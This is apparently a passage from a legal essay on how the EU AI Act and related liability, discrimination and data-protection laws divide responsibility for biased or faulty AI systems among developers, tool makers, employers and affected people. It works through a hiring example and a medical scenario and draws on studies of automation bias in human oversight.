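The duty to inform companies like B is the final Act's main response to the complaint that upstream developers escape accountability. The minimum information, listed in Annex XII, includes the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of input and output it handles, its licence, the technical means for building it into other software, and the type and origin of its training data.

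B could learn from this that the model reads Polish, accepts documents of up to 200 pages and was trained mostly on public web pages. These facts help B connect the model to its tool, but B can't learn from them whether the model gives lower scores to Polish women who have taken parental leave, which B must find out before it sells the tool.

Article 53 requires more than the items on the list, because the information must also enable B to comply with its own duties. B can argue that this includes what A knows about bias, but A may never have tested the model on CVs.

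If A's answer is inadequate, B can complain to the AI Office, which, as Mätzler notes, has opened a reporting channel for downstream firms. The Office can demand documents from A and ask the Commission to fine A. B had no such authority to turn to under the 2021 draft. But B may hesitate to report a supplier it cannot easily replace, and a complaint could take longer than B can wait before selling its tool.

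The AI Office could make such complaints less necessary by recommending a standard set of test results for common high-risk uses. For recruitment, A could report how its model scores paired CVs. B would still have to test its own tool, but it could compare models before choosing one. It could also more easily avoid a developer that refused to publish any results.

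## Human oversight and the ability to correct faults

Firm B can complain to the AI Office about firm A's model only after somebody notices a fault. For high-risk systems, the Act relies partly on people who supervise the system during use. Critics object that these people often cannot recognise a fault or repair its cause. Human oversight is the clearest test of the complaint that duties fall on parties who cannot carry them out.

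### How the Act divides oversight

Article 14 concerns how the provider designs the system. B must build its CV-ranking tool so that people can supervise it effectively while employer C uses it. B can build safeguards into the tool, specify safeguards for C to put in place, or do both. For example, the tool could ask for a reason before anyone rejects applicants in bulk, and the instructions could tell C to have a second recruiter read every tenth rejected CV. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with the 2026 amendments included, B must enable C's recruiters, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

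- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the tool
- stop the tool safely

Article 26(2) requires C to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. If C gives a recruiter 300 ranked CVs to review in one morning, an override button will not make the oversight adequate. But the Act sets no minimum time per decision, and the European Commission's *Article 26* shows that C remains free to organise its own staff.

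When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Oversight is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The recruiter therefore has to catch the errors that B's design and testing missed, and these are unlikely to be obvious.

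Some scholars think Article 14 binds only developers. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues that it must be read together with Article 26(2), because building controls achieves little if nobody is assigned to use them. Constantino's earlier article, *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), criticised the draft for its limited coverage of the supervisors' own responsibilities. Article 26(2) partly addresses that criticism.

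Constantino also thinks a deployer could plausibly deny responsibility for oversight if the developer had not built the system to allow it. C might try this defence if B's tool had no way to reverse a rejection. As a complete defence, it seems weak to me, because Article 26(2) contains no such exception and C would have to explain why it kept using a tool it could not supervise.

The Act does not define "effective" oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. B could tick a checklist box for having an override button. It could also run an experiment by planting twenty wrongly ranked CVs and counting how many the recruiters find, but the Act doesn't say how many they would have to find.

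*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies deploying AI point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough to show human oversight. A chart can identify the supervisor, but an inspector would also need to know what training that person had and how much time they had for the task.

### A weaker duty to train staff

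Article 4 requires providers and deployers of all AI systems, including low-risk ones, to address their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. They must do the same for contractors and others who operate a system on their behalf.

The 2024 version of the Act required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since the 2026 amendments, they have only had to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The legislators said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones. The Commission and member states must now help companies, partly through published examples of how to comply.

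The original duty was not very demanding either. According to the European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, companies did not have to measure what their employees knew. The amendments also did not change Articles 14 and 26(2), so from December 2027 C will still need a competent and trained person to supervise the tool.

The change matters more for systems that are not high-risk, and for recruitment software until that date, because Article 26(2) does not apply to them. C could probably comply with Article 4 today by offering its recruiters a suitable short course, even if some learned little. This weakens one of Constantino's remedies, which relied on the old Article 4 to make companies educate their staff. Constantino hoped that better-educated staff could challenge a system's output even when its developer had forgotten to build in the necessary controls.

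### Why the person at the screen may take the blame

Edwards used human oversight as an example of a duty that only deployers can put into effect, although many of them buy their systems off the shelf. Together with the complaint that deployers cannot inspect a system or demand changes to it, this gives the following argument:

1. Oversight works only if the supervisor can detect an error, has the authority to act, and can get the cause fixed.
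2. The deployer's staff often cannot detect the error.
3. Only the developer can fix the cause.
4. The deployer's staff are still the ones who supervise the system and visibly make the decision.
5. They therefore take the blame for faults that they could neither see nor repair.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

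One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system signaled a valve to close, and the operators thought the valve had closed when it was actually stuck open. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly the plane by hand at high altitude, where it normally flew on autopilot. In both cases, the operators made serious mistakes and took much of the blame, although the system's design had made those mistakes more likely.

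A later case shows how hard it can be to divide blame fairly. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Police accused the safety driver of streaming a television show at the time. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver may well have deserved blame, but so did the people who designed a system that depended on her constant attention.

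In hiring, the second step of the argument is often true for a statistical reason. Suppose 200 people apply to C for a job, and 40 of them mention part-time work. If they are as well qualified as everyone else, a shortlist of 20 should include about four of them, but B's tool picks only one. A recruiter who reads the CVs one at a time will probably see nothing strange, because each rejection looks reasonable by itself.

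Even a recruiter who counts them cannot rule out chance, which would produce one or none in about 6% of such shortlists. After ten similar vacancies, the shortlists would contain about ten such applicants instead of 40, which chance could not plausibly explain. C may need years to fill ten similar jobs, but B could see the pattern within weeks if its customers shared their results.

Other steps in the argument are too strong. A recruiter who retrieves a good CV from the rejected pile has protected that applicant, even if the tool keeps making the same mistake. The claim that only the developer can fix the cause is also not quite true. A can correct its model, but B can sometimes compensate for the fault in its own software, and must correct or withdraw a tool that does not comply with the Act. The gap lies with A, which has no general duty to repair its model when B finds a bias in it.

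The conclusion also treats a company and its employees as the same. The Act's fines for poor oversight would normally fall on C, not on the recruiter. C's managers might still blame the recruiter internally, but the recruiter would have a good answer under Article 26(2) if C had provided neither training nor enough time.

Constantino's example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, shows the difference between correcting one decision and repairing a system. From 2016 the scheme compared people's benefits with their annual tax records and made them prove they did not owe money. In 2019 a federal court found it unlawful. Constantino blames the government for relying on the system without human checks.

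The method itself was wrong because it assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly over the year. More checks would have helped, but a caseworker could only have cancelled false debts one at a time while the system produced more. The government could have fixed the method because it controlled both the system and its use, but C has no such control over A's model.

### Do people catch an AI's mistakes?

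Experiments suggest that people who oversee AI systems often do not correct the systems' faults. The most relevant experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), tested 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants received recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow both, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

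Participants made less gender-biased choices with the fair AI, although their own prejudices still had some effect. Later interviews showed that they put their company's interests before fairness and needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. People who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotypes.

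Expertise helps, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. For 12 of the mammograms, the suggestion was wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
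| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

These results cast doubt on whether an override button and a qualified person are enough. Article 14 requires B to help recruiters "remain aware" of automation bias, but someone can know about the bias and still give in to it. The radiologists' results support Article 26(2)'s competence requirement, since the most experienced did more than twice as well as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, but even they missed over half of the errors. In the first experiment, a fairer system reduced discrimination but human supervision of an unfair one did not, which is a reason to put the main duty on the developer.

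None of the experiments tested a complete arrangement under Articles 14 and 26(2), with a well-designed tool, clear instructions, trained staff and enough time. Participants judged individual cases and did not monitor results over months, which is how a company would be most likely to notice a biased ranking. In the mammography experiment, almost a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. Errors may be rarer in real use, which could make people even less watchful. The experiments show that human oversight can fail badly, but they do not establish how often it will fail when it complies with the Act.

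People may also override an AI when it is right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As AI improves, a person who checks every decision may therefore add less than one who looks for patterns and handles complaints.

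### What companies say about the division of duties

Two small interview studies give some idea of how companies experience these problems. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, held one-hour structured interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. They found the participants through their own professional networks. Most worked in technology companies, but none was a machine-learning engineer. Some of the answers bear directly on the three things a supervisor needs:

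- Detection: 13 of the 15 said that people need to be able to understand a model's decisions. Eight thought that AI systems had too few people in the loop, and four were worried about how well professionals were trained.
- Authority: some participants had noticed bias but felt unable to act, because they expected resistance or their managers had dismissed such concerns before. A senior data analyst described managers choosing between versions of a model mainly on their expected profit.
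- Repair: ten said they had to have "blind faith" in third parties' compliance. Even a visit to a supplier would not really tell them how it managed its AI.

Ten participants wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some were certain that the AI provider was ultimately accountable, while others thought that fragmented development had made it unclear who was. Departments also tried to pass compliance work to one another because they saw it as administration that distracted them from their main job. The problem of many hands can thus occur inside C as well as between C, B and A.

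The second study, from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, used 15 semi-structured interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers chose companies of different sizes and civil society groups, including both providers and deployers of AI. The German AI Association supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. The interviews took place before the 2026 amendments and well before the high-risk rules apply, so interviewees mostly described what they expected.

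A representative of Jungheinrich, which makes forklifts, described the division of information as a chicken-and-egg problem. The provider cannot tell deployers everything they need to know because it does not know what they will do with the system. A legal technology firm had a similar problem with open-source models because it could not find out how the developers had trained them.

Deployers were nervous about their duties under Article 26. One provider said it had to reassure customers, and a large industrial company with more than 4,000 software applications expected an "insane administrative effort" because almost all of them would soon contain AI. That fear seems exaggerated, since Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems.

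Some developers, by contrast, thought legislators had given them too much responsibility. Jarek Kutylowski of the translation company DeepL spoke of "legislators shifting responsibility onto developers". Another AI company objected to compulsory human involvement in judging employees' performance, arguing that human ratings are subjective too. It has a point, but a manager's rating usually affects one team, while a biased tool can affect the staff of every company that uses it.

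Each study is based on 15 interviews, so neither can show how common these views are. But they suggest that the problem extends beyond small deployers with no technical knowledge, because people in technology companies also struggled to check their suppliers.

### Why the employer still has to answer

There is a good case for giving C substantial duties even if it can't repair the tool. C knows things that A and B can't easily find out, such as what the job involves, whether recruiters read past the top twenty names, and which applicants complain. B might see that its tool ranks people with recent sales experience highly, but only C knows that it is now hiring someone to run a warehouse.

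C can also stop using the tool, and must do so if it has reason to think the tool poses a risk. It doesn't need A's training data to do this, because its recruiters can go back to reading CVs themselves. Stopping is harder for a hospital that has reorganised its work around an AI system and no longer has enough staff to manage without it. But the hospital chose to depend on the system, and it could have kept a workable alternative.

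C's choice to automate is also a reason for it to answer to D, the rejected applicant. C bought the tool to save time and money, and should spend some of what it saves on supervising the tool. It would be odd if C could avoid responsibility for its hiring decisions by buying a tool it did not understand.

The Bertelsmann study is more doubtful about this. It notes that the law presumes deployers know more about a system while it is in use, but that providers may sometimes be better placed to supervise it. It proposes removing Article 26's monitoring duties where general liability law already requires the same care, while keeping the duties to report serious incidents.

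I think they are right about the information but wrong about the remedy. A liability claim normally comes after the harm, and D may never discover that the tool was unfair. A monitoring duty lets an authority intervene without waiting for D to sue. It would work better if B had to give C useful data to monitor, such as a monthly count of how many applicants with part-time work or career breaks reached the shortlist. Article 14 arguably already requires this for a tool that ranks people, because it obliges B to help supervisors detect "anomalies", and a recruiter who sees one CV at a time cannot detect an anomaly that only shows up across many applicants.

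## Complaints and compensation for people harmed

The 2021 draft gave D, the rejected applicant, no way to complain about firm B's tool or claim compensation. Edwards thought this was incompatible with a law meant to protect fundamental rights. Under EU data protection law, complaints from individuals and activists had proved as important to enforcement as the regulators.

Edwards wanted people to be able to complain about any AI system, not only high-risk ones, and to get redress for the harm it caused. Edwards proposed an EU ombudsman who would group similar complaints from different countries, pass them to regulators as a priority and help organisations sue on behalf of many people. Complaints would also have to reach the system's designers. The final Act adopted only part of this proposal.

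### Complaints and explanations

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The system need not be high-risk, and D would not have to prove any loss. But according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and follow its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline and does not entitle D to a decision. Under data protection law, by contrast, a complainant can go to court if the authority gives them no news for three months.

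A complaint can still help later applicants, although it would not compensate D. An authority that has sufficient reason to think B's tool endangers fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the tool breaks the Act, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and set a deadline of no more than 15 working days.

D has more difficulty complaining about firm A, which trained the underlying model. Article 89 gives downstream providers such as B, but not affected persons, the right to complain about providers of general-purpose models. D can still complain to the national authority, which can ask the Commission to act. Employees may be better informed than D, and Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. An engineer at A who knew the company had falsified its documentation could report this with legal protection against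 dismissal.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. People probably cannot use this right before December 2027, because it depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems.

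Employer C might tell D that the tool ranked 200 applicants by experience and skills, that D came 143rd, and that recruiters read only the top 20 CVs. D would then know that no person had read the application. D still might not learn why the tool gave it such a low score, because C may not know and Article 86 does not require B or A to explain anything to D.

Neither article lets D claim damages from anyone. The final Act does fall under the EU's directive on representative actions, which allows approved organisations to sue companies on behalf of consumers. This partly meets Edwards's request for group actions, but a job applicant is probably not a consumer under the directive.

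### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over AI under national law. A claimant would still have had to show that someone was at fault, for example by neglecting a legal duty. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, examined the proposal before its withdrawal. For a high-risk system, it would have worked roughly as follows:

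1. The claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, and the court orders the provider or deployer to disclose relevant evidence about the system, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that it breached its duty of care. The company can try to prove otherwise.
3. In certain cases, the court also presumes that the fault caused the system's output, or its failure to produce one.
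4. The claimant proves that the output caused the damage.

In D's case, a court might have ordered B to disclose its bias tests. If the tests showed that B had ignored a known bias against part-time workers, D would have had evidence of fault. But D would still have had to prove that the low ranking led to the rejection, and that national law allows compensation for this kind of loss.

Wachter points out that the proposal also excluded cases in which a person made the decision with advice from an AI, so a company could have avoided liability by adding a token human. C, for example, could have argued that its recruiters, not B's tool, rejected D. This exclusion is hard to justify because people in the hiring experiments often followed a biased AI's recommendations.

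In February 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. It formally withdrew the proposal that October. Axel Voss, Parliament's lead negotiator on the directive, objected that companies would face 27 different national systems and that only the largest technology firms would benefit. Kosma Złotowski, who drafted the opinion of Parliament's internal market committee, had called the directive premature because the AI Act and new product liability rules had only just been adopted.

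It was reasonable to wait and see how the new laws worked before adding another. But the product liability rules do not cover losses like D's, so waiting was much easier for companies than for people in D's position.

### The new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It imposes liability without fault, so an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

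The new rules cover products that companies first supply or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text applied only to products from "after 9 December", while the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither covered products first supplied on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

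Software now clearly counts as a product, even if customers only use it online. The preamble to the signed text of the law, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), adds that AI providers are manufacturers. The definition of a manufacturer covers whoever develops a product as well as whoever puts their name on it. It could therefore include a contractor that wrote a whole tool for B, although the contractor is not liable if it proves that it did not place the tool on the market.

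The maker of a defective component is liable too, if the component made the finished product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. A model inside a diagnostic tool is very probably a component. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

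A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and the effects of the product's ability to learn. A manufacturer can't make a dangerous product safe just by listing every possible side effect. This is stricter than the AI Act's rules on intended purpose, which give more weight to a provider's exclusions.

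Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The directive deals more directly than the AI Act with AI that changes after sale, because the Act has an exemption for older systems.

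Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost earnings after an injury | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Pain and suffering after an injury | Yes, if national law compensates it |
| Family photographs that faulty software deletes | Yes, but there may be no financial loss if a free backup exists |
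| A photographer's work files | No |
| Wages from a job the applicant did not get | No |
| Discrimination or loss of privacy by itself | No |

The directive removes the optional €70 million limit on a manufacturer's total liability and the €500 threshold for property damage. An injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or could reasonably have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

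### How evidence and presumptions work

Someone injured by software rarely has access to its test results. A claimant who makes a plausible case can therefore ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable way.

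The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the damage came from an obvious malfunction, or the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. A missing log can trigger the presumption if the law required the product to keep one. Edwards proposed linking liability to compliance with the AI Act, and the presumption partly does this. However, the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028, so claimants have to rely on other safety laws until then.

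If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. In complex cases, the court must presume a defect, causation or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. According to the preamble, claimants need not explain an AI system's inner workings to show excessive difficulty. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

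Member states had to write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so with less than four months left before the deadline. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands hoped to finish in the autumn, so more states may have finished since.

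A directive binds states, not companies, so in a country that misses the deadline for writing it into national law, an injured person generally cannot sue a company on the basis of the directive. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the state may have to compensate people for losses caused by its delay.

### A patient with a missed tumour

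Suppose that in 2027, in a country that has adopted the new rules, a medical software firm sells a hospital a tool that looks for tumours in lung scans. The tool uses A's model, which runs on A's servers. After A updates the model, the tool starts to miss small tumours in scans from older machines. It misses one patient's tumour, and the doctor relies on the result. Another doctor finds the tumour eight months later, by which time the patient needs a much bigger operation.

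The patient can sue the medical software firm as the manufacturer. The court can order the firm to disclose its tests and logs, which might show that the tool's detection rate fell after the update. The firm cannot argue that the defect arose after sale, because it agreed to A's updates. It also cannot reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the doctor, because a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. The patient might also sue the hospital for negligence under national law.

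Causation could be harder to prove. If the patient would have needed the same operation anyway, the tool's failure caused much less damage. The patient may benefit from a presumption of causation, since delayed treatment is a typical result of a missed tumour, but the firm can rebut it with medical evidence.

The patient can also sue A, but must show that A's model was itself defective and made the tool defective. It isn't clear how well the public is entitled to expect a general-purpose model to read lung scans. If A had advertised the model for medical imaging, the patient would have a strong argument. If A had clearly warned against medical use, A could argue that the model was safe for the uses people could expect and that the medical firm chose the wrong component. The directive also exempts a component maker from liability if it proves that the defect is due to the finished product's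 design.

If both firms are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either. If the medical firm were bankrupt, for example, the patient could collect an entire €90,000 award from A. The firms can then argue over how much each should bear. A's standard terms might limit what the medical firm can recover from A, but they cannot limit the patient's claim. If A is based outside the EU, the patient may also be able to sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

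The directive therefore gives an injured person a way to seek compensation from the developer, which the AI Act does not. The main uncertainty is how courts will decide whether a general-purpose model is defective, since no court has yet had to do so under the new rules.

### The rejected applicant

D has lost the chance of a job, which is a purely financial loss, and may have suffered discrimination. The new directive covers neither by itself. If D developed a medically recognised depression, that illness could in principle count as damage, but D would have to show that the tool was unsafe, not just unfair.

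Discrimination law is D's best route, and C is the obvious defendant. EU law prohibits discrimination in recruitment by sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. It also covers indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group without good justification. If B's tool marks down part-time work, and more women than men have worked part-time, D could argue that C discriminated indirectly by sex, and it would be no defence that C did not intend to discriminate.

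A person who claims discrimination must first establish facts that suggest it, and the accused party must then prove that there was none. Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice help claimants. In Danfoss (1989), the Court held that if women earn less on average and the employer's pay system is completely opaque, the employer may have to prove that the system does not discriminate. In Meister (2012), a software engineer in Germany applied twice for the same job and got no interview. The Court held that she had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that its refusal to give her any information could count as evidence of discrimination.

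Neither case involved AI, but C would be in a weak position if it could not explain its ranking and the shortlist contained few women. D still needs some evidence of a pattern and may have to act quickly. In Germany, for example, an applicant normally has two months from the rejection to make a claim.

It is much less certain that D could sue B or A under these rules, because neither decided whom to hire. US law may go further. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed an applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplies recruitment software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling only let the case proceed, and it does not bind EU courts.

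The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets D ask C for a copy of the data it holds on D, including the score. It restricts decisions that significantly affect people and rely solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case (2023), which concerned a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a person's score is itself such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. C therefore could not avoid the rule just by having a recruiter click "reject" on everyone below the top twenty.

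A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In 2025, the Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. D could use this ruling now, without waiting for Article 86.

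The GDPR also allows D to claim compensation for financial loss or distress, but D must prove a breach, actual damage and a causal link. C is again the most likely defendant because it decides why and how to use applicants' data. B usually processes CVs on C's behalf and is liable only if it breaks its own duties or ignores C's instructions. If B also uses the CVs to improve its products, it may become responsible for that use. A is further removed from the applicants' data and would not necessarily be liable just because its model ranks women lower.

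D has a realistic claim against C but probably not against A. C could try to recover its costs from B, and B from A, but only if their contracts or national law allow it. A may therefore never have to pay for the harm caused by the biased model it trained.

### Dividing liability by the source of the harm

The EU's rules mostly assign liability by a company's place in the chain. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, proposed also looking at where the harm came from and whether the system keeps changing. They distinguish problems that arise independently of the companies and users involved, such as out-of-date data, from problems that arise from strategic behaviour, such as attempts to trick the system:

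| Source of the problem | System deployed once | System updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Outside changes or missing data | Developer | Developer |
| Strategic behaviour | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

Their example of a system deployed once is AI that reads number plates at a car park. If the country changes its plate design, the developer should supply an update. If someone gets in with a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. A chatbot that learns from its users is different, because both the developer of the model and the company offering the chatbot can help stop people feeding it biased data.

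Kretschmer and colleagues propose replacing the AI Act's complex high-risk rules with a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly when a system is continuously updated. Developers could not pass this duty to their customers by contract, and could escape liability only by disclosing enough about their inputs. This would address the gap in a developer's duty to repair its model when others find a bias.

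The scheme fits the hiring example less well. If A's training data contained too few successful part-time workers, the developer should be liable, but it is unclear whether the developer is A, B or both. The proposal has two roles, developer and deployer, and in its chatbot example the deployer is the company that offers the finished product. By that logic, B would be the deployer and C would have no role. The source of a problem may also be hard to identify. If applicants learn to fill their CVs with words that raise their scores, honest applicants fall in the ranking, but the same might happen if the tool's data were out of date.

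The Product Liability Directive avoids this difficulty by letting an injured person claim from any liable company and leaving the companies to divide the cost. It also treats attacks differently, and does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a hacker exploits a defect in the product and injures someone, even if the product was deployed only once. That is better for the injured person, who should not have to find out why the data were wrong before being compensated. The distinctions that Kretschmer and colleagues draw would be more useful afterwards, when the companies argue about their shares.

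Liability alone could not replace checks before sale, because many people never discover that an AI system has harmed them. An applicant whom a system wrongly rejects may assume that another applicant was better, whereas someone who is injured usually knows it.

### Would stricter liability help?

Wachter criticises the EU's liability rules for largely excluding intangible harm, such as discrimination, and for requiring evidence that is too hard for ordinary people to obtain and understand. Product liability cases are also rare. Wachter cites Commission figures of between 209 and 452 a year across the EU. Those figures are for the old directive, so the number of people who use the new one could be different.

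Wachter proposes liability without fault, a full reversal of the burden of proof, and compensation for a wider range of harms. The Product Liability Directive already allows claims without proof of fault, so reversing the burden of proof would change it more. A manufacturer would have to show that its product was not defective, even if the claimant had little evidence that it was. Wachter also wants authorities to be able to order redesigns, temporary bans and outside audits, because companies may treat damages as a cost of doing business.

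The hiring example supports this last point. In the earlier example, one of 40 applicants with part-time work reached the shortlist instead of about four, so each had a 2.5% chance rather than 10%. If one of the 20 people on the shortlist gets a job paying €40,000 a year, the average loss in the first year is:

(10% − 2.5%) × 1/20 × €40,000 = €150

Hardly anyone would sue for €150, although the same fault across 1,000 such vacancies would cost applicants €6 million in total. Courts can award more than €150 under discrimination law because it also compensates for the unfair treatment itself. In Germany, an applicant who would not have got the job even without the discrimination can receive up to three months' pay, which is €10,000 for this job. Even so, a group action or an order to correct the tool would do more than a few separate lawsuits.

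There are serious objections to making developers pay for every such loss. A model can affect millions of people its developer knows nothing about, and it is often impossible to tell which of them would otherwise have got the job. Insurers would struggle to price that risk. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that heavy liability for developers favours large firms, which can bear legal risk more easily, and may steer research towards uses where someone else is liable. A small company might stop offering its model for recruitment even if the model was less biased than the alternatives.

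Businesses are worried about the new directive. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions of defect and causation. At a meeting in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that inconsistent national laws could fragment the market and increase litigation. This concern has some basis. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden plan to use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants to obtain a presumption. Such differences support making the rules more consistent, but not necessarily weakening them.

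A more modest change would let courts in discrimination cases order evidence from the companies that made an AI system, as well as from the employer. D could then sue C and use B's and A's test results to show a pattern. A would not have to compensate every rejected applicant, but it could no longer keep evidence of a known bias from the court. Small developers would have to keep and produce test records, but this would cost them much less than open-ended liability for lost jobs.
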